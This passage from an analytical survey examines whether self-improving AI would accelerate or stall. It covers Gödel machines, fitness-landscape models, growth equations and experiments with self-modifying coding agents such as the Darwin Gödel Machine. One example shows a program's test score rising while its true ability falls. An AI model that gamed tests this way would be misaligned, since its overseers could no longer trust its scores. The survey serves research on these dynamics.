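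If the machine finds no proof that new code is better, it keeps its original code, even if much better code exists. Schmidhuber accepts this, and also that in some environments the machine could never prove an improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make this limit precise in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They give a program a score of 1 if it finishes and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is better, the machine has to prove that the old one scores 0. An old program may score 0 because it runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that does. A machine that accepts only proved improvements will therefore miss infinitely many good changes, although it will never accept a bad one.

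Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The machine's first proof searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the language has 16 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is one part in 16<sup>20</sup>, so the search takes roughly 10<sup>24</sup> times as long as running that program directly. Computer scientists can still call this efficient in theory, because the factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

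The machine may later replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow one to find the proof for that change. Some of these proofs could be short. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling a subroutine's speed if switching to the faster version takes almost no time. The designer could also start the machine with a much better proof searcher and a stock of useful theorems. That would make the search easier, but some improvements would still have no proof.

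*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes another difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*, for a machine that relies on proofs when building successors. The machine has to prove that its successor's logic is consistent, because an inconsistent logic can prove anything, including that a harmful action is safe. But Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't provide this proof for a successor that uses the same logic. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that proofs about the outside world start from assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

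*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* notes that working systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, replace proofs with tests. Tests are much easier to run, but a program can get worse over a long series of passed tests. Moser and colleagues give an example with ten tasks and a time limit. The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to pass any of them. Each update makes the program fast enough to pass one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

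### Costs that the models leave out

Each model gives the searcher something that a real system would have to work for. The last column of the table shows what.

| Model | Designs | Step rule | Effect of greater ability | Result | What the searcher gets for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| niplav | Points on fractal terrain | Move to the highest point within reach | Checks more points per step | Sudden jumps in 9 of 14 runs | Unlimited checks in one step, and outside growth |
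| Wang | A finite set of programs | Write a candidate and keep it if its score is better | Writes better successors | Number of steps grows with log *n* for *n* programs | A perfect score for future improvement |
| Harris | An endless one-way tree | Programs design successors, and people allocate computing power | Leaves more descendants in the long run | Highest reachable fitness, if fitness is bounded and programs can lock copies | A population that tries every possible successor |
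| Luuk | NK landscapes with 100 parts | Test one change and keep it if it helps | Picks the best test more often | 1.8 to 8.9 times faster, to about the same fitness | Knowledge of the largest gain before testing |
| Gödel machine | Any program the hardware can run | Rewrite the code after proving that this beats waiting | Can improve the proof searcher itself | Each switch is better than waiting | Correct axioms about itself and its environment |

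Much of the progress in these models comes from letting the searcher evaluate its options without spending time or tests. In niplav's two-dimensional grids, a searcher with twice the intelligence checks four times as many points at each step. If it could check points only twice as fast, each step would take twice as long, and the jumps would arrive later or matter less. In Luuk's simulation, a searcher that had to measure every gain before choosing would need up to a thousand tests to pick one change.

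The first four models therefore assume a form of A1 instead of testing it. The Gödel machine does account for the time its search takes, since time spent on proofs leaves less time to earn rewards, but its theorem doesn't establish how soon the machine will find an improvement or how large that improvement will be.

A real searcher can sometimes gain a similar advantage with extra work. For example, the search program that a language model wrote in the earlier experiment relied on data from 300 previous runs, which were worth doing only if the program could guide enough later searches.

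## Returns to intelligence: when search gains outrun rising difficulty

Premise A2 of the acceleration argument is that a system's gain in search ability outweighs the rising difficulty of the next improvement. In most models with an improving searcher, the effect of ability on the search is an assumption, so these models can't support A2. Researchers have looked for evidence in human evolution, the history of technology and recent AI research.

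### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much ability a system gains by applying its current ability to improving itself. He compares this to a chain reaction in uranium, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. Self-improvement would likewise keep growing only if each gain led to a further gain at least as large.

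Delays matter as well. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. The reaction doubled every two minutes because some neutrons appeared only after a delay. It would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same ratio and no delay.

Yudkowsky also sets out the case for a "fizzle", in which returns are only logarithmic because the search space is so vast. A million units of work would then bring a gain of about 13.8, and reinvesting that gain would add only another 0.000014. Returns grow even more slowly on the most rugged NK landscape, where the best fitness found increases with the square root of a logarithm.

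Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Selection is a blind search process, and it did not become much better during that time. If a search process of constant ability could make steady progress, he argues, one that improves with each step should speed up. He expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a system too weak to improve itself much gets stuck, a stronger one accelerates, and few systems fall in between.

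One objection is that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time and hidden the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky replies with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size *P* and, if it spreads, takes about 2 ln(*P*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. He allows for an exception, in which small gains in intelligence brought unusually large reproductive advantages, perhaps because people preferred clever mates.

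The fossil record is reasonable evidence that an uphill route led from apes to humans and did not become much steeper on the way. It is weaker evidence about what lies beyond human intelligence, or about AI systems, whose designs form a different landscape. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find the climb no harder than evolution did, because they can aim for designs that have no useful intermediate forms. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times. But he acknowledges that evolution had a long head start.

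### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument in *The Singularity* (2010) depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. If each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations.

This result is very sensitive to small changes. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before (9%, then 8.1%, and so on). Intelligence then keeps improving forever but stays below 2.7 times its starting level.

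Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says Turing's design abilities differed only slightly from an average person's, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had used up the easy improvements. It can't show that the thesis holds over many generations. Thorstad adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability need not rise together.

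Both objections seem right. The proportionality thesis states what A2 would need, and one example is not enough to establish the thesis. Yudkowsky quotes a later version in which Chalmers applies it only to systems of a certain class, so the thesis could hold for a while and then fail.

### Hanson's and Thorstad's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small team or a single AI system could race ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange on the question, which began in 2008. Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The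 team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replies that what matters is how quickly a team's output feeds back into its own ability. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not change their brains. An AI system could improve the algorithms it thinks with. It could also run as many copies, which might supply some of the small insights Hanson has in mind.

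Hanson's objection is mainly about where acceleration would happen. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicts that AI will eventually make the world economy double every month to a year, instead of every couple of decades. That acceleration would be spread over many organisations, so A2 could hold for the whole economy even if it failed for every individual system.

Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines exceed people in intelligence by about as much as people exceed mice. This claim is stronger than A2, and he thinks it is extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence. That seems fair, but acceleration could transform AI research long before machines were that far ahead.

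Thorstad's most direct challenge to A2 is that good ideas become harder to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

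Rising difficulty alone doesn't refute A2, because A2 is about how difficulty rises relative to ability. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because research effort grew fast enough to offset falling productivity. *From Grind to Grasp* adds that shared methods and results reduce how much work each researcher has to repeat. But investors and universities supplied the extra effort for chips, whereas a self-improving system would have to supply most of it from its own gains.

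Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant but the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Some of the slow parts are physical, such as mining materials, generating energy and building chip factories. Yudkowsky answers that a capable system would look for ways around obstacles, and that it could improve its software first, without waiting for new factories. He may be right about the early stages, but the tenfold limit holds unless the system finds a way to speed up or avoid the last tenth.

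### The growth equations

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines an equation that many models of self-improvement share:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>.

Here *A* is the system's ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *k* is a positive constant, and the exponent *r* describes the returns. When ability doubles, progress becomes 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1 − *r*</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

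| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 17 hours | 2.0 years |

In this equation, A2 means that *r* > 1. Growth is then faster than exponential, and infinitely many doublings happen in a finite time (3.4 years for *r* = 1.5), which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects ability to become infinite. The equation would stop fitting at some point, but might first fit well over a very large range of abilities.

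A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 helps explain what determines *r*:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1 − β</sup>.

*L* is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only 62%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises.

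Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that *A* is their efficiency. A system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same computers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1 + λ − β</sup>.

So *r* = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.3. Ord notes that this model describes a growing number of AI researchers, not more intelligent ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

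### Acceleration without a singularity

Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Ord's simplest example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln *A*. The logarithm of *A* then grows exponentially, so *A* itself is the exponential of an exponential, but it is finite at every moment. For the more general equation d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), the time needed to get from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity is

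∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity.

A singularity occurs only if this integral is finite. With *f*(*A*) = *A* ln *A* it is infinite.

Ord argues that this becomes the normal case once a model includes the time a system takes to build its successor, which he calls the *generation time*. The differential equations assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next, but training a new model can take months. If every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can't become infinite in that period, however large the gains are.

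Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and ability to grow without limit. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total is infinite and there is no singularity, even if ability multiplies by 2<sup>*A*</sup> each time. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, the total is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to ability.

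An early model by Ray Solomonoff, from 1985, shows why generation time matters. AI systems double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take just under four years, but after that speed doubles once a month, which is extremely fast growth without a singularity.

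Ord thinks that in the most plausible explosion, growth would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, become a fast exponential once that time can't fall any further, and finally level off at some limit. A2 would be true only in the first phase. He adds that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Estimates for AI research

When the growth rate of *A* is steady, researchers can estimate λ/β by dividing it by the growth rate of *L*. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of *A* is δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>, which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*.

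Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this method to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use an estimate that the efficiency of training algorithms triples each year, and assume that research inputs (staff and computing power for experiments) also triple. Because the two growth rates are equal, λ equals β and *r* is 1, the border between slowing down and accelerating.

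That would be the result if AI did all the research. At present AI only assists, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly a more capable model raises research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points.
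2. With a ratio of 1, tripling research effort is what it takes to keep efficiency growing three times as fast at three times the level of efficiency.
3. For acceleration without any growth in outside inputs, the seven points must therefore more than triple research effort. This requires a gain of at least 15% per point.
4. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. Four times over 16 points is about 9% per point.

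Research effort has to triple whenever efficiency triples, or the percentage growth rate falls. At 9% per point, seven points raise research effort only about 1.9 times. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker still. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year when all stages of development are counted. If research inputs still only tripled, the ratio would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below the 9% average. That average may also hide a recent rise. If all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth nearly 19%.

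In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems right, because the estimates are too close to the border to support a confident answer either way.

Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Better algorithms may also help only on larger computers, in which case software progress would stall if computing power stopped growing.

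### From landscapes to growth rates

The growth equations don't explain the value of β, but the shape of the landscape can, because it determines how many designs a searcher must test to find a better one. The following calculation combines the NK results with the growth equations and does not come from a published source.

Take the landscape where every part affects every other, with normally distributed contributions. The best of *m* designs has a fitness *f* of about √(2 ln *m* / *N*), so reaching *f* takes about *m* = e<sup>*Nf*²/2</sup> tests. If a searcher with fitness *f* tests *s*(*f*) designs per day, its fitness rises at the rate

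d*f*/d*t* = *s*(*f*) e<sup>−*Nf*²/2</sup>/(*Nf*).

To keep fitness rising at a constant rate, the searcher must test designs faster and faster. With 100 parts, it must test them 44 times as fast at a fitness of 0.4 as at 0.3, about 5,000 times as fast at 0.5, and about 1.5 million times as fast at 0.6. A2 therefore fails on this landscape unless small gains in fitness bring huge gains in speed.

A different spread of design values leads to a different result. Suppose the share of designs with a value above *x* is *x*<sup>−α</sup>, for *x* above 1. This is a power-law tail, and a smaller α means that outstanding designs are less rare. The best of *m* designs then has a value of about *m*<sup>1/α</sup>, so reaching ability *A* takes about *A*<sup>α</sup> tests. If a searcher with ability *A* makes *A*<sup>λ</sup> useful tests per day, then

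d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1 + λ − α</sup>/α.

This has the same form as the research equation, with α in place of β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than α.

| α | Improvement from ten times as many tests | *r* if λ = 1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1.5 | Faster than exponential |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 | Exponential |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 0 | Linear |
| 4 | 1.8 times | −2 | Proportional to *t*<sup>1/3</sup> |

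If λ can't exceed 1, a blind sampler accelerates only when α is below 1. A tail with α below 1 is so heavy that the average value of a design would be infinite if the tail went on forever. No finite set of designs has a tail that goes on forever, so the acceleration would eventually have to end.

On the normally distributed landscape, *Nf*² corresponds to α and rises as the searcher climbs. With 100 parts, it is 9 at a fitness of 0.3 and 25 at 0.5, so a 1% improvement takes about 9% more tests at the lower level and about 25% more at the higher one. A researcher who measured β early in the climb and assumed it would stay constant would be far too optimistic.

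AI research does not look like blind sampling from such a landscape. If research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then α is about equal to λ, so α is at most about 1. Either good designs are surprisingly common, or researchers know enough about the landscape to avoid testing most of the bad ones. The second explanation seems more likely, because a searcher can gain a lot by learning which parts interact.

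### Search models of technology

Economists and physicists have used similar models to explain why products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. In 2000, Philip Auerswald, Stuart Kauffman and colleagues modelled a production process as a recipe with many steps, where the cost of each step depends on how that step and some of the others are carried out. Firms in the model try small changes and keep those that reduce costs. The model produced learning curves like those of real factories, in which costs fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

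In 2011, James McNerney and colleagues studied a simpler model in which the effect of interaction can be worked out by hand. Changing a component gives new random costs to a group of *d* components, and the designer keeps the change if the group becomes cheaper. Once the group's cost has fallen to a small fraction *c* of its original level, a new set of costs beats it only if all *d* of them are low, which happens with probability proportional to *c*<sup>*d*</sup>. A successful change lowers the cost by an amount proportional to *c*, so the cost falls at a rate proportional to *c*<sup>*d* + 1</sup>. After *t* attempts, it is roughly proportional to *t*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>.

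A tenfold reduction in cost takes ten times as many attempts with *d* = 1, a thousand times as many with *d* = 3, and a hundred thousand times as many with *d* = 5. Interaction between components slows improvement severely but never stops it, because each attempt draws new costs and the designer can't get trapped at a peak. In a product whose components differ, the ones that are hardest to improve eventually determine how fast the whole product improves.

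If we define ability as 1/*c*, the chance of a design exceeding ability *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−*d*</sup>. The number of interacting components, *d*, therefore takes the place of α, and so of β. A searcher with λ = 1 would improve exponentially if components didn't interact and more slowly if they did. In this model, strong interaction (premise S1 of the stalling argument) makes progress ever slower but doesn't stop it, so S1 counts against A2 more than it supports S3.

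The economist Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that if researchers draw new techniques from a distribution with a power-law tail, productivity can grow at a steady rate only if research effort grows exponentially. The history of computer chips fits this pattern. Jones later showed that a much thinner tail is enough for steady growth if researchers combine existing ideas. With *n* ingredients there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible recipes, so adding ten ingredients multiplies the number of recipes by about a thousand. Even if the best recipe improves only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, it improves in proportion to *n*, and exponentially if *n* grows exponentially.

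Jones's result assumes that researchers can find the best recipes among all these combinations. On a landscape where every part affects every other, they would have to test nearly all of them, which soon becomes impossible. Combining ideas therefore supports A2 only if the searcher can predict which combinations are worth testing.

### Why the scale for ability matters

Thorstad also argues against rapid growth by pointing out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

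Ord points out that whether the gains in chess look linear depends on the scale. Chess uses Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and another 400 points raises them to about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Both descriptions are correct, so we can't tell from the chess record whether returns are diminishing.

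Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that makes an error in 1% of its tasks completes an average of 100 tasks per error. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000, and at zero errors it is infinite, although the system has only become perfectly reliable at those particular tasks.

The value of *r* also depends on the scale used to measure *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so *r* is 1 when measured using *A* and 0 when measured using its logarithm. Ord notes that whether growth leads to a singularity depends less on the scale, because if *A* becomes infinite at some moment, so does its logarithm.

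The same problem affects the landscape calculation. On the most rugged landscape, fitness rises very slowly, but we could instead measure a design by the number of tests needed to find one as good. On that scale, a searcher's progress is the number of designs it tests, so progress accelerates whenever the searcher gets faster, even though better designs are no easier to find than before.

Researchers can avoid this problem by considering the whole loop, from research effort to better systems and back to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that the units of capability then cancel out. If the index's points were half as large, each point would add half as much research effort, but the same improvement in algorithms would bring twice as many points.

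## Evidence from AI systems that rewrite programs

Since 2025, researchers have built AI systems that rewrite programs, including their own code, and test each new version. The landscapes of real programs are not random, so the records of these systems help show which of the earlier results matter in practice.

When the scores in such a record stop rising, the system may not have reached a peak. The table lists three possible causes and a way to check for each.

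| Cause of a plateau | What is happening | How a developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| True peak | No permitted change improves the design | Try all the permitted changes, or a large random sample of them |
| Lost variety | Better designs are one step away, but the system keeps proposing the same few changes | Let a different model, or random mutation, propose changes |
| No headroom in the test | Designs are improving, but their scores are already near the maximum | Run the same designs on a harder test |

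Premise S3 of the stalling argument is that small improving steps soon end far below the best design. Only a true peak supports this premise, and only if the peak is low.

### When a language model repeats itself

A walker in the NK model can try any neighbour, but a language model chooses which changes to propose and may keep choosing the same ones. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this with programs that steer an agent around a grid. They asked a language model to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so selection played no part. They ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs.

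To ignore superficial changes, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing". In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so over 93% of its steps in those chains returned to a skeleton it had already used. A typical chain contained about 10 different skeletons, compared with about 143 for classical mutation, which replaces a random piece of the program with random code.

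A search with so little variety can stop almost anywhere. The best of *n* random structures ranks on average in the top 1/(*n* + 1) of all structures, which is the top 9% for 10 structures and the top 0.7% for 143. A language model's structures are probably better than random ones, but a search that has tried only ten can appear to have reached a peak when it has barely started.

A different instruction can reduce this repetition. When the instruction asked for "exploratory modifications", the model averaged 140 skeletons over 30 chains, about as many as random mutation. When it asked for "a small mutation", the average was 1.7. Results also varied by model. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one, although Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction. A developer may therefore be able to end this kind of plateau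 by changing one line of a prompt, but the right change is hard to identify because instructions with similar meanings gave very different results.

The experiment used one small language and counted new structures without measuring whether they were useful. Gurkan and colleagues also leave open whether selection would get a model out of its loops.

Random mutation has the opposite weakness, since most of the variety it produces is useless. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, 2026) used both methods on a benchmark of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few example grids. A small language model wrote some starting programs for each puzzle. A genetic algorithm then mutated and recombined 8,000 programs at a time for up to 200 generations, favouring those that got more squares right in the example grids.

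The model's own programs solved 2 of 60 puzzles, and the genetic algorithm solved 4 more, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations. Some runs made no progress for several generations and then jumped, as a search on a neutral network would.

Runs that started from random programs solved nothing. One of them got 93.5% of the squares right without finding the rule, so a high score did not mean that a solution was close. But Dyachenko changed the set-up between these runs, so they can't show how much the language model's programs helped.

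Dyachenko suggests diagnosing a failed run from the shape of its score curve. A low, flat score probably means the programming language can't express the rule. A high, flat score may mean a local optimum, and if the score is still rising, the run may only need more time. An inexpressible rule is worth adding to the table above as a cause of failure, because no search method can find a design that its design space doesn't contain. But the shape of the curve isn't enough to distinguish a local optimum from a neutral network with a distant exit.

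### Keeping versions that score worse

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent mentioned earlier, consists of a fixed language model and Python code that controls the model's instructions, tools and working methods. The agent can rewrite the code but not the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran it for 80 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
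2. Have another language model read the record of a failed task and suggest one general improvement.
3. Have the chosen agent make that improvement to its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The new agent enters the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, so the system doesn't follow premise S2, which says that a system keeps a change only if it helps. The chance of choosing an agent in step 1 is proportional to

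1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the tasks and has ten working offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth of them and has none. The search therefore keeps returning to neglected versions.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with several restricted versions. SWE-bench contains real problems from software projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

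| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps the archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, but that version kept its latest edit even when the edit made it worse, so the result doesn't show that hill climbing fails. The version that always modified the best agent is much closer to S2, and it achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. Climbing from the best design therefore worked fairly well, though not as well as keeping weaker designs too.

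Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A strict hill climber would have rejected both. The drops in score may have been real valleys in the fitness landscape or measurement error, since a score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points.

The comparison also gives some advantages to the full system, which cost about $22,000 per SWE-bench run, compared with about $10,000 each for the versions without an archive and with a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report only one SWE-bench run.

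The last row of the table is direct evidence for premise A1 of the acceleration argument, that better systems search better. This premise is only an assumption in most of the mathematical models. Letting improved agents do the editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and raised the number of edits that produced a working agent from 26 to 41 out of 80.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is much weaker evidence for compounding. *What Improves, Who Drives It* uses "improver" to mean the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Only the part of the machine's improver that applies changes can improve. The language models, the tests and the rule for choosing a parent stay fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that modifies them. A more direct test of compounding would give agents from rounds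 20, 40, 60 and 80 the same budget to each improve the same starting agent. If later agents produced larger gains, the ability to improve agents would be growing too.

The experiment also gives some evidence that an agent's parts interact (premise S1). With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the code evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% and the starting code scored 19.0%. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the code evolved on Polyglot with two other models, it beat the starting code by only a little over one point. The value of a change to the code therefore depends on the model the agent uses, and replacing the model may move the peaks.

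### Good agents with poor descendants

Choosing parents by their scores assumes that agents that code well also have descendants that code well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this on completed searches in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent, they compared the score used to evaluate it during the search with the best score among its descendants.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's own score and its best descendant's score was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. In a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's own score therefore accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

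The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the combined success rate of the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 25 of 50 tasks and its two offspring solve 20 and 18, while agent B solves only 20 but its offspring solve 27 and 28. The combined rate is 42% for A and 50% for B, so the system would favour B for further modification. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score. Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the measure would not include the score it was meant to predict.

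The result fits the idea that ability at a task and ability to improve have different landscapes. An agent could be at a peak for programming while a weaker agent has a clear route upwards. But noise could explain part of the effect, because an agent's own score may rest on a few tasks, whereas a family's score combines many more. The family's score would then be the better predictor even if coding and self-improvement were the same ability. Retesting every agent on many more tasks would help separate the two explanations.

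In a direct comparison with 800 task attempts per system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 32 (53.3%). The systems differed more in computing time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, although some of that difference came from running edits and tests in parallel.

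### Better evidence, and a test that runs out

The systems described so far usually learn from one failed attempt at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. Comparing lineages lets a useful method spread between them, somewhat as sexual reproduction combines genes.

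Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. An agent has *L* parts, *d* of them wrong, and each task needs *k* particular parts to be right. If a task that needs four parts fails, the fault could be in any of the four. If the same fault made another task fail, and the two tasks share only two parts, the fault must be in one of those two, so a random guess is twice as likely to be correct.

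In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the system with comparisons beat the other systems whenever comparisons made a successful repair more likely. Without that advantage, it did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The simulations can't show how to escape from a peak, because their landscape is additive and its only peak is the ideal design. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are more complicated.

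The model does show why a rising benchmark score can be misleading. The chance of solving a task is

((*L* − *d*)/*L*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If an agent has 20 parts and each task needs four of them, an agent with ten wrong parts solves 6% of tasks. Correcting one part raises this to 9%, but correcting the last wrong part raises it from 81% to 100%. Scores can therefore accelerate even if the system corrects parts at a constant rate and never gets better at finding faults.

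On a set of about 60 Polyglot tasks, the real system raised an agent's score from 50.8% to 93.2% with 24 edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of edits and tests. Removing either kind of comparison reduced the gain sharply:

| | No comparison across tasks | Comparison across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **No comparison across lineages** | 77.9% (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 74.6% |
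| **Comparison across lineages** | 79.7% | 93.2% |

Taken at face value, this is sign epistasis in the design of a self-improving system. Comparing tasks lowers the score by 3.3 points on its own but raises it by 13.5 when the system also compares lineages. A developer who tested the features separately might have discarded task comparison. However, the 3.3-point drop amounts to only two tasks, Liu and colleagues ran few repetitions, and the Mendel Gödel Machine selects its test tasks differently from the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

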